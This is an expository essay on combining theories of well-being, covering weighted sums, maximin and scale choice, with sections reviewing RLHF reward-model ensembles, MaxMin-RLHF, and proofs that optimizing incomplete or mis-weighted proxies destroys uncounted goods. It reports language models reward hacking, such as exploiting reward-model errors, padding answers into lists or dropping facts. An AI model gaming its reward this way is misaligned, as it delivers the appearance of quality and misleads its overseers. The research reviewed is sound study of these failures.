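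If we multiply the scores on theory 1 by 10 in the original example with three theories, the ranking of plans on theory 1 stays the same, just as it would if we switched from centimeters to millimeters. But an equally weighted sum now gives the core about 7.0 units, achievement 4.9 and each of the other richer goods 0.05. The planner might think she is treating the theories equally, but the change of units has in effect raised theory 1's weight to 83%.

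Theories of well-being have no common unit. A hedonist might count hours of pleasure at a given intensity, and a desire theorist might count satisfied desires, weighted by strength. Neither can say how many hours of pleasure equal one fulfilled ambition. Dividing each theory's scores by its best achievable score puts them on one scale, but this assumes that the best available life is equally good on every theory. It also makes the scale depend on what people can do. If someone invents a drug that causes extreme pleasure, the best achievable score on hedonism rises, and ordinary pleasures count for less even though they haven't changed.

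Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes a similar problem in population ethics, where philosophers compare populations of different sizes. Some care about total well-being, some about average well-being and some about avoiding suffering. A planner might set an exchange rate between the total and the average that seems sensible for today's population. If technology then allowed a far larger population, the total could grow so much that the average stopped affecting her choices. Eckersley also considers a "parliament" in which theories vote, and softmin, a function that prioritizes the lowest score while still responding to the others. He argues that both have a version of the same exchange-rate problem.

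He proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should sometimes treat two outcomes as incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. The Pareto comparison does this. In the example, the plan with 9 units in the core and the plan with 6 units each in the core and achievement are incommensurate, because one is better under theory 1 and the other is better under theories 2 and 3. Amartya Sen's intersection approach is similar, since it ranks options only where all reasonable weightings agree.

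Eckersley proves that when our principles rank three options in a circle, we have to leave at least two of the three comparisons open. Suppose they imply that B is better than A, that C is better than B, and that A is better than C. If we declare only A and C incommensurate, the other two rankings still imply that C is better than A, so A and C are comparable after all.

However, declining to rank two plans doesn't decide between them, and a budget has to be settled by a deadline. Eckersley lists several things a system could do when it faces incommensurate options, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but he admits that none of them is ideal. Doing nothing has the same problem as the Pareto rule, because it keeps the status quo by default.

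### The argument for adding up

The best-known argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi was combining the preferences of people, but the mathematics is the same if we put theories in their place. It needs three assumptions:

1. Each theory ranks gambles by their expected score, which is the average score weighted by probability.
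2. The planner also ranks gambles by the expected value of some score of her own.
3. If two gambles are equally good on every theory, they are equally good for the planner. If one is better on every theory, it is better for her too.

The planner's own score must therefore be a weighted sum of the theories' scores, plus a constant that doesn't affect her choices. The third assumption implies that her valuation of a gamble can depend only on its list of expected scores, one for each theory. The second implies that the value of a coin toss between two plans must be the average of their values. A valuation that meets both conditions has to be linear in the scores, which means that, apart from the constant, it multiplies each score by a fixed number and adds the results.

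Maximin breaks one of these assumptions, as the twelve-unit example shows. Three plans each put 6 units into the core and 6 into a different richer good, and the lowest score in each plan is 2.45. If the planner chooses among the three by rolling a die, the expected score on every theory is about 3.27.

If she applies maximin to expected scores, she values the die roll at 3.27 and thinks it better than any of the plans it could lead to, so once the die has landed she wants to roll it again. Someone who ranks gambles by the expected value of their outcomes could never think a gamble better than every one of its outcomes.

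She might instead apply maximin to the plan that results from the die roll, which makes the roll worth only 2.45. Spending 9 units on the core and discarding the other 3 scores 3 on every theory, so she would prefer that to the die roll, even though the die roll has a higher expected score on every theory. This preference breaks the third assumption.

Harsanyi's critics have replied that a fair lottery can be better than any of its outcomes. If two people need one kidney, tossing a coin gives each of them a chance, which neither would have if a doctor picked one. This is a serious point about people, but it is weaker for theories, because nobody is treated unfairly when the lottery doesn't select hedonism.

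A more damaging objection is that many theorists don't supply the numbers the argument needs. An objective-list theorist may think that friendship and knowledge are both good without thinking there is any rate at which to trade one for the other, and she may have no view about gambles between lives. Even when every theory comes with a score, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. The planner has to choose the units before a credence of 60% can serve as a weight, so Harsanyi's argument doesn't solve the scale problem.

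### The case for caution

Maximin has defenders too, most famously Rawls. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) restates his argument as a game. A Dæmon designs a world, and a hostile Angel then decides which of its inhabitants the Dæmon will become. The Angel will always choose the worst life, so the Dæmon should make the worst life as good as possible. In our case, the planner would choose a plan and an adversary would then choose which theory of well-being is true.

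Robert Nozick objected that Rawls's reasoning is too averse to risk. The objection applies at least as well to combining theories, because the truth about well-being doesn't depend on the budget and no opponent chooses it to make the outcome worse. Cousins also shows how extreme maximin is, since it counts moving well-being from someone better off to someone worse off as an improvement even if nearly all of it is lost. Applied to theories, maximin gives up an enormous gain on one theory for the slightest rise in the lowest score.

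Caution is more attractive when the planner can't defend her weights. In the case of the ascetic, the weighted sum gave enjoyment nearly half the budget at a credence of 60% and nothing at 55%. Few people could claim to know their credence in a theory of well-being to within five points. If the ascetic is right, the planner has also done great harm for a small expected gain.

She can be cautious without going all the way to maximin. Cousins gets milder rules by weakening the Angel, and Tampubolon and Boche (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Welfare Measure for Resource Allocation with Algorithmic Implementation*. They study how to share resources such as transmission power among the users of a wireless network, and they set five conditions on a measure of the network's overall welfare. For example, the measure must never fall when users' scores rise, and it must double when every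 score doubles. Any measure that meets the conditions is equivalent to computing a weighted average for each weighting in some set and taking the lowest result. This is an ordinary weighted average if the set contains a single weighting, and maximin if it contains every possible weighting.

One rule in between is to maximize the average of the few lowest scores. For the planner with an austere theory and three others, averaging the two lowest scores has the same effect as letting the adversary put at most half the weight on any one theory. The table compares her choices.

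| Rule, with the austere theory included | Core | Each richer good |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin on the original scores | 12 | 0 |
| Average of the two lowest scores | 11.1 | 0.31 |
| Equal weighted sum | 10.1 | 0.63 |
| Maximin after dividing by each theory's best score | 9 | 1 |

The choice of scale affects the result more than the choice of rule. Maximin appears at both ends of the table, so a planner who debated at length how cautious to be, but accepted the scale the scores came in, would have focused on the less important choice.

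### Reward models and the worst case

AI researchers have tested the worst-case rule. Their experiments show what can happen when someone optimizes hard to raise the lowest of several scores, though none of them tests theories of well-being.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train language models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a "reward model" to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. But the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. One remedy is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake.

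In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its preferences. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. In some runs, they also mislabeled a quarter of the preferences, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

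The researchers first tried the simplest kind of optimization, generating up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. All three rules beat a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually led to overoptimization, while the minimum and the disagreement penalty did not. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, this second penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance suffered noticeably.

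Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, using real human preferences for two of the tasks. The minimum generally did worse than other rules, though it slightly beat the mean with smaller models on one summarization task. The differences between rules were small, and it mattered more whether an ensemble's members had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. On the summarization task, the largest ensembles with separate pretraining won 90% of comparisons with the original model's summaries, against 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for the average single reward model.

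Eisenstein and colleagues also ran into the planner's problem with scales. The standard way of training a reward model fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of a model's scores for a prompt would fit the preferences equally well. They point out that if models differ in this way, the minimum is meaningless, since it mostly picks out the model with the lowest offset. The austere theory took over the budget because of the same defect. They fixed it by training each model to keep its scores close to zero on average, which they could do because the offsets carried no information. A planner can't assume this about theories of well-being, since one theory might score lives lower than another because people really are worse off by its standard.

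No rule helped with mistakes that all the models shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, because a summary with little information contains few errors. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these outputs high scores, so neither the mean nor the minimum score could be used to detect the problem.

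### What later work adds

More recent papers explain when each rule makes sense. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the minimum are two ends of one formula. If *r* is the uncertain score of an answer, they replace it with

−*β* log E[*e*^(−*r*/*β*)],

where E is the expected value and *β* sets the degree of caution. As *β* grows very large, the formula gives the mean. As it approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, it comes to the mean minus the variance divided by 2*β*, which is a version of the disagreement penalty that Coste and colleagues tested.

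The planner facing an ascetic could use the same formula. With credences of 60% and 40%, she gives enjoyment 5.75 units under the mean rule and none under the minimum rule. At *β* = 100 she gives it about 3.2 units, at *β* = 10 about 0.54, and at *β* = 1 about 0.06. Moderate caution therefore reduces the amount of the contested good without eliminating it. But she still has to choose *β*, and the right value depends on the units of the scores, so the scale problem returns.

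Hahami and colleagues criticize the minimum for discarding every score except the lowest. Suppose eight of ten reward models like an answer and two flag it as bad. The minimum would be the same if nine of the ten had flagged it. They think the rule suits cases where a reward model could be wrong by any amount in some direction, and they attribute its weak results in earlier experiments to ensembles that were too small or whose models were too alike. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the worst-case score, applying it to a training method without a separate reward model.

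A theoretical argument also favors the mean. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward, and it derives how quickly the average of an ensemble approaches the true reward. But averaging can't remove a mistake that every member makes, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that estimating the risk from shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble.

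These results apply only partly to theories of well-being. The members of an ensemble estimate the same thing, so when they disagree at least one is wrong, and averaging tends to cancel their errors. Hedonism and desire theory aren't estimates of the same thing. If hedonism is true, mixing in some desire theory makes the planner's target less accurate, and adding more theories won't fix that. She may still have good reasons to use a weighted sum, but she can't expect it to converge on the truth. The finding about shared errors does apply, since if every theory on her list leaves out the same thing, no rule for combining them will reveal it.

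### Training for the worst-off group

Another line of research is closer to the planner's situation because it deals with people who want different things. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing that a single reward model trained on everyone's preferences in effect averages them. The smaller and more distinctive a group is, the worse the average fits it. In one test, a reward model trained on ten times as many users from one group as from another predicted the majority's preferences with 71.6% accuracy and the minority's with only 42%, which is worse than guessing.

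They instead sort users into groups by their preferences and train one reward model for each group. At each training step, they check which group the language model serves worst and adjust the model to serve that group better.

They first tried this by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write movie reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% wanted positive reviews and the other 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

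They then used a model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 simulate the users. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the trained model better than the original. The first figure in each pair is for group A and the second is for group B, the minority in the 10:1 mix.

| Set of preferences | Maximin | Single reward model, even mix | Single reward model, 10:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
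| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Group B does much better under maximin than under a single reward model trained on the 10:1 mix, and group A loses nothing. The comparison somewhat overstates maximin's advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained it on an even mix of users. Against a single reward model trained on the same even mix, the advantage is 8 points for one group in P1 and at most about 3 points elsewhere. The test used only 50 prompts, so a gap of one or two points could easily be chance.

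Nothing here looks like a collapse to a lowest common denominator. As the allocation example suggests, the worst-off group can gain without much loss to the other because a review can be both positive and short, just as a budget can include both knowledge and achievement. A group that wanted negative reviews would be a harder test, because its preferences would conflict with the majority's as the ascetic's do with those of the lover of enjoyment. Maximin might then produce bland reviews that neither group liked much.

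Later researchers have mostly tried to soften the rule. *MPO* (2025) shows that the maximin objective is a weighted sum whose weights make the total as low as possible, which matches what Tampubolon and Boche proved for networks. *APPA* (2026) objects that Chakraborty and colleagues' method concentrates each update on the worst-off group and discards what the other groups could contribute. Its own method gives every group some weight at every step.

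Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared the minimum, the maximum, the average and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly. They treated each country in the Pew Research Center's global surveys as a group and trained a 2-billion-parameter model to predict how people there would answer 2,554 questions on topics such as politics, religion and technology. They report that the adaptive rule was consistently the fairest and that its overall accuracy was competitive with that of the other rules.

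Their fairness index measures how similar the groups' scores are, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when all the scores are equal. They also report how well the model matches each group's answers, which is necessary because the index ignores how high the scores are. For the twelve units, the core-only plan scores 3.46 on all three theories and the better plan scores 4 on all three, so both get a perfect 1 for fairness.

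## What strong optimization does to goods left out

The core-only planner spent none of her 12 units of money on achievement, knowledge or enjoyment, because her target gave them no weight. She was dividing new money, so she could only fail to provide these goods. A planner who keeps raising her score can also take resources away from goods that people already have. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when this does damage. The paper is about AI systems whose designers can specify only part of what they want, but its mathematics applies to any planner with an incomplete target.

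### Why the uncounted goods go to the floor

Suppose *L* attributes of the world matter to people, such as health and friendship. The true value of a state of the world, *U*, rises whenever any attribute rises. So does *C*, the amount of resources the state needs beyond those available, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

The planner's target includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and her score rises with each attribute included. She changes the world step by step, within the resource constraint, until her score is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the route she takes.

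Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every uncounted attribute is at its floor. To see why, suppose the planner has finished and some friendship remains above the floor. Friendship uses resources, so reducing it slightly would free some that she could use to improve health slightly. That would raise her score, which counts health but not friendship, so she can't have finished.

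She doesn't need to dislike friendship for this to happen. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Its members have limited time, so they stop caring how original their papers are and send journals variations of the same paper.

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it might even be the best state available, if the uncounted attributes matter little compared with the resources they require.

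### Health, resources, friendship and achievement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers put only the first two into the target because these are easier to measure.

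The same arithmetic applies to a core-only target. Let the four goods be health, resources, friendship and achievement, each with a floor of 0, and let the planner count only the first two. She begins with a society that has 3 units each of health and resources and 6.4 units each of friendship and achievement, for a total value of 18.8. Suppose she raises the two core goods equally and takes equally from the other two.

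| Health and resources, each | Friendship and achievement, each | Planner's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the planner helps people, because they were short of health and money and a small sacrifice of friendship yields about twice as much health. Total value peaks at 20, when all four goods are equal. After that, each further gain is worth less than what she sacrifices for it, but her score keeps rising, so she has no reason to stop.

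Most of the loss comes between the last two rows, where her score rises by 1% while friendship and achievement disappear and total value falls from 16 to 14.1. A planner who stopped slightly short of the maximum would have kept some of both. This supports the suggestion that the lowest-common-denominator charge might apply to a very powerful optimizer but not to an ordinary ministry, which rarely gets within 1% of the maximum on any measure.

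### How low value can go

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem describes when the loss has no limit. Pick any level of value *u*, however low. Theorem 2 says that optimizing any incomplete target will eventually bring total value down to *u* or below, on two conditions:

1. For every *u*, the set of states that satisfy *C* ≤ 0 and are worth at least *u* is compact. This means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction ends up with something either unaffordable or worth less than *u*.
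2. At least one uncounted good has a low enough floor.

The first condition is also necessary. If it fails, a planner could optimize some incomplete target without driving value down indefinitely. The condition tends to hold when goods have diminishing returns, so that each extra unit adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses.

An example from Neth shows why the floor matters. Total value is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. The planner can choose any combination with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, but she counts only happiness. The best available state has about 3.32 of each good, for a total of 6.64. If beauty can't fall below 0, she ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25.

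If we lower the floor to −5, happiness rises only to 4.32 and the total falls to about −0.7. With a floor of −10, the total is about −5.7. Happiness cannot exceed 4.32 on this budget, so the planner gives up more and more beauty for gains in happiness too small to notice.

For some richer goods, a very low floor is hard to imagine. The floor for knowledge is knowing nothing, and the floor for achievement is probably accomplishing nothing. Friendship can turn into hostility and enjoyment into suffering, but a planner who counts health and happiness would take much of that harm into account. So Theorem 1 seems the more realistic guide to what a core-only planner would do. She would leave people with healthy lives that contain little else, and that outcome is bad enough to support the critics' argument.

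### Neth's criticism

Neth thinks that optimizing an incomplete target is dangerous, but he argues that compactness is the wrong way to explain the danger.

Theorem 2 doesn't show that people end up worse off than they started. In his example, a planner who begins with 3 units each of happiness and beauty reduces total value from 6 to 4.25. If she begins with 2 of each, she raises it from 4 to 4.25, because she has only 2 units of beauty to lose. With the four goods, a core-only planner who begins with 3 units of each would raise a society's total from 12 to 14.1, even though she would eliminate friendship and achievement. For people who have very little of anything, a core-only target could be an improvement.

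The other problem is that compactness can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose no state is worth less than zero. Then every state with *C* ≤ 0 is worth at least zero, and the set of these states is unbounded because the theorem ignores the floors at this stage. But a planner can do damage even when there is a worst possible life. Neth shows that we can map all the values in his example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. Compactness then fails, yet the planner makes the same choices and moves just as far from the best state.

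He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance**: in every affordable state with the highest total value, at least one uncounted good is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance**: at least one uncounted good is above its floor now, and every affordable state in which that good is at its floor is worse than the present one.

The planner is guaranteed to miss the best state under Minimal Balance, and to eventually leave people worse off than they are now under Actual Balance.

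In the four-good example, the best state has 5 units of everything, so Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance holds too, because without friendship the most anyone could get from the other three goods is about 17.3, less than the 18.8 people start with. For the society that starts at 12, only Minimal Balance holds.

A society can end up worse off even if it doesn't meet Actual Balance. A society that starts at 15 doesn't meet it, because people could do better than 15 without friendship. But the core-only planner takes away achievement as well, which would leave them with 14.1.

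Neth also measures the loss. The ideal loss, the gap between the best state and the planner's final state, is 5.9 in the four-good example. The actual loss, the gap between the starting state and the final one, is about 4.7. If a planner could discover and pursue people's true good with a loss of less than 5.9, it would do better than by maximizing the core.

Measuring these losses requires a scale of value, but the two balance conditions don't. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only a judgment about which states are best. This makes the conditions useful with theories of well-being. An objective-list theorist may refuse to say how much knowledge a friendship is worth, but she can still say that a life without any friendship is worse than the one people have now.

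Neth's results, like the original theorems, concern the long run and don't show how soon the losses will come. They also assume that the planner controls everything that matters, and Neth notes that other influences could keep the uncounted goods above their floors. A health ministry can take money from an orchestra, but it can't easily turn people's evenings with friends into extra hours of nursing, as a planner with much more control over their time could.

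### Does the core ever have enough?

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that more of a counted good always raises the planner's score. This is false for some necessities. For example, supplying more food doesn't raise the score once everyone has eaten well.

Suppose that, in the four-good example, health and resources stopped counting once each reached 5. Reaching that point would use half of the planner's budget of 100, and the other half would be enough for 5 units each of friendship and achievement. She would have no reason to spend the remaining money on those two goods or to divert it from them. If people could use it as they liked, they might do very well.

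Health is the hard case because people can almost always have a little more of it. In *Justice in the Distribution of Health Care*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1993) examines an old ideal on which health is the chief good. It includes what he calls the principle of rescue, that it is intolerable to let people die to save money when treatment could have kept them alive. A society that followed this ideal would keep spending on medicine until more spending brought no gain in health or life expectancy.

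Dworkin thinks this is absurd. People would live slightly longer, but their lives would hardly be worth living. No society has ever tried it. In earlier centuries people could endorse the ideal without spending much, because doctors had so little to sell. Dworkin argues that new technology has changed this, and that medical costs have risen mainly because there is so much more to buy. When critics call some of the new techniques wasteful, they usually mean that the benefits are small. Screening all women under fifty for breast cancer may not save many lives for the money, but it presumably saves some.

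A planner who counts only health would have to pursue every available health gain, even if it meant sacrificing other goods. Better medical tools worsen the problem because they give her more ways to turn other goods into health.

The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a related objection to Rawls in 1973. Some medical procedures might keep very sick people barely alive at such expense that everyone else became poor. If the sick were the worst-off people, a rule that always puts the worst-off first would seem to require the procedures anyway. A group whose needs can never be fully met could absorb the whole budget, much as the austere theory did under maximin.

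Actual governments are far from this point. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, medical services made up 14% of American output in 1991, compared with 9% in France and Germany and 8% in Japan and Britain. Many Americans already thought their share was too high.

Some of the intuition behind rescue survives Dworkin's criticism. In a letter to The New York Review of Books about costly leukemia treatments, a reader argues that most people would probably accept any cost when treatment can prevent an early death and restore someone to more or less normal life. This supports giving some treatments priority over other spending, but it doesn't support a target that ranks the last week of a very long life above every friendship in it.

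### Friendship as a means to health

A core-only planner has a reason to protect friendship if friendship keeps people alive, and there is good evidence that it does. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad et al., 2010) pooled 148 studies with about 309,000 participants. Over an average of seven and a half years, people with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of survival than those with weaker ones, regardless of age, sex and initial health. In 2025 the World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection linked loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year.

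Most of this evidence is observational, so some of the association may come from other differences between sociable and isolated people. But suppose the association is entirely causal, and that in the four-good example each unit of friendship adds half a unit of health. The planner's score is now health plus resources plus half of friendship. She chooses about 6.7 units each of health and resources (not counting the health that friendship adds), 3.3 units of friendship and no achievement.

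So the core-only planner still provides some friendship, but less than it should. A planner who also valued all four goods for their own sake would choose about 6.5 units. The core-only planner would also favor whatever kind of company prolongs life with the fewest resources, perhaps a weekly lunch club, which would help lonely people a lot but wouldn't replace a close friend.

How much friendship the planner keeps depends on how much it still adds to health. If each unit adds only a tenth of a unit of health, she chooses about 0.7 units of friendship, and if it adds nothing she chooses none. Suppose friends keep people alive partly by noticing symptoms and getting them to a doctor. A wrist monitor and a taxi could do the same. If a drug also prevented the bodily effects of loneliness, the planner could produce health without company, and the link in the mortality studies would no longer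 give her a reason to preserve friendship. This would be a case of splintering caused by the planner's own search for better tools.

We can't learn from studies of past behavior whether the link would hold, because nobody in them had access to such a drug. Neth points out more generally that correlations can disappear under optimization, and he thinks Theorem 1 helps explain why. An optimizer will move resources away from friendship as long as they could produce more health in some other way.

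How badly a correlation fails depends on the kinds of exceptions to it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim at it. The paper models the measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the paper finds only a very weak version of the problem. The problem is worse if the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, and its extremes are more common than the goal's. The measure and the goal are then negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

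Here we can treat health as the measure and good company as the goal. If the methods of staying healthy without friends all have modest effects, the healthiest people will usually still have friends. But if a few of those methods are extraordinarily effective, the healthiest people may be those who gave up company for a strict medical regime.

### Counting every good and getting the weights wrong

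A planner who uses maximin or a weighted sum counts every good that any of her theories values, so she isn't in the position that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. But she can still trade the goods off at the wrong rates. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study targets like hers, which they call tradeoff proxies. Her score rises with every good that matters, as true value does, but it may give the goods different relative importance.

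A target is called "η-catastrophic" if optimizing it increasingly hard eventually brings expected true value down to η or below, whatever method of optimization the planner uses. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which nobody can increase one good without reducing another. If the possible amount of each good is limited, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on this frontier has a true value of η or less.

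Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve more people, or buy expensive ones and please fewer. For some such objectives, the highest-scoring plan sacrifices satisfaction completely.

In the four-good example, the worst state on the frontier has 10 units of one good and none of the others. It is worth 10, less than the 14.1 that a core-only planner achieves. So a target that counts every good can lead to a worse outcome than one that leaves out half of them. The table shows where a planner ends up if she multiplies each good by a fixed weight and maximizes the sum. True value still counts all four goods equally.

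| Weights on health, resources, friendship, achievement | Final amounts | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7 | 15.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 9.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 12.8 |

The second row is encouraging for a planner who is sure that health and resources count but thinks friendship and achievement are as likely as not to count. She might give the latter two half weight, which yields 19.0, slightly better than the 18.8 that people started with. Moderate errors in the weights do little harm here, and even a small positive weight does better than none. The serious loss in the last row comes from giving one good ten times the weight of each of the others.

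Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that harmful targets exist, not how likely anyone is to adopt one. They also find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape. This can't happen in the four-good example, because the worst state has none of the four goods and every tradeoff proxy gives the planner a reason to leave it.

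Their other results concern targets that match true value almost everywhere. In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. Its target exactly matches people's scores for three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. They prove that such a target always exists in a world that varies continuously, however small the permitted disagreement. They build it by adding a narrow spike to the score at the worst state, and admit that this construction isn't very natural.

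In a less contrived case, an Oregon state commission tried to ration medical care by cost-effectiveness. According to Dworkin, its computer ranked capping a tooth above removing an appendix. An appendectomy saves a life but costs four or five thousand dollars, and dentists could prevent a great deal of toothache for the same money. The commissioners had counted both benefits but traded them at a rate nobody could accept. They saw the mistake at once and changed their definitions, because everyone knows appendicitis can kill. A planner who gave friendship a tenth of its proper weight would have more trouble noticing the error, since people disagree about the proper weight.

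## Rawls's primary goods as the shared target

A planner who counts every good has to weight them, and people disagree about the weights. Rawls tried to avoid this problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by proposing that institutions look at the means citizens have, which he called primary goods, and let each citizen decide how to use them. Primary goods are a natural comparison for a core-only target, since both consist of things that people with very different aims can use.

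### What is on the list

In its later form, Rawls's list has five items:

1. basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought and the right to vote
2. freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a variety of opportunities to choose from
3. the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility
4. income and wealth
5. the social bases of self-respect.

By self-respect, Rawls meant a person's conviction that her plans are worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry them out. A government can provide some of the conditions for self-respect, such as equal standing as a citizen, but it can't provide self-respect itself. Rawls thought a person usually also needs to belong to at least one group whose members value what she does.

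The table compares the list with survival, health and resources, which critics say are all that a robust target contains.

| Good | Among the necessities? | Place in Rawls's account |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Yes | Not listed; he later said that meeting basic needs may have to come before everything else |
| Health | Yes | A "natural" good, outside the social list |
| Income and wealth | Yes | Listed |
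| Basic liberties | No | Listed, equal for everyone, and first in priority |
| Free movement and choice of occupation | No | Listed |
| Powers of office | No | Listed |
| Social bases of self-respect | No | Listed; he thought self-respect perhaps the most important primary good |

Health is the only item on both lists. Rawls grouped it with intelligence and imagination because institutions influence them but don't distribute them as directly as income or votes. The awkward result is that a society could do perfectly on the social list while many of its members were ill. The philosopher Norman Daniels later tried to fill this gap by arguing that health care protects fair equality of opportunity.

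Rawls's list goes well beyond the necessities but leaves out richer goods such as achievement, knowledge, deep friendship and intense enjoyment.

### Two reasons for the same list

Rawls justified the list in two ways. In the first, from 1971, he asked what people would choose if they had to agree on principles of justice without knowing their talents, social position or plan of life. They wouldn't know what their own good was, but they could assume they would want primary goods, since a rational person wants these whatever else she wants. This is close to Taylor's reasoning about markers, except that Rawls looked for means that serve many plans of life and Taylor looked for agreement among theories of well-being.

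In the 1980s, Rawls conceded that he had left it unclear whether his account of primary goods was a claim about human psychology or about morality, and settled on morality. He described citizens as free and equal people who can act on fair terms of cooperation and can form, revise and pursue their own view of a good life. Primary goods are what they need to develop and use these two capacities over a whole life. A survey showing that some people don't want more income would count against the psychological claim but not the moral one.

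The second justification is less useful to someone who wants a proxy for well-being. It explains why citizens may claim certain things from one another, and it could be correct even if people with more primary goods did not have better lives. A planner who uses the list as a welfare target therefore has to rely on the first justification, which depends on a factual claim that could be false.

### A measure of claims

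*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) separates the measure in a theory of justice (what to distribute) from the rule (how to distribute it). Primary goods are Rawls's measure. His rule is that basic liberties must be equal, that people must have fair opportunities to reach desirable positions, and that any remaining inequalities must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He gave the liberties priority, so a government can't raise incomes by taking away the right to vote.

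The last part of the rule does require institutions to maximize the prospects of the worst-off group. A planner who pursued only that goal could do the damage that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, by turning people's evenings with friends into paid work. Rawls's liberties protect friendship by limiting what she controls. If people may choose their occupation and associate with whom they like, she can't force them to spend their free time working, even though her measure doesn't include friendship.

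Letting citizens choose their own ends can also produce more of the richer goods than having a planner choose for them. Suppose three citizens each accept one of the theories from the twelve-unit example and each gets 12 units of money. Each will put 6 units into the core and 6 into the one richer good she values, and so score 4.90 by her own theory. The planner's best single plan for all three scores only 4.

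This advantage depends on each citizen being right about her own good. If one theory is true of everybody, two of the three citizens have spent half their money on something worthless to them. The average score is then 3.27, below even the core-only plan's 3.46. Rawls accepted that people may use their share of primary goods badly and held them responsible for their own ends, so the grass-counter can have her full share and still spend her life counting blades of grass.

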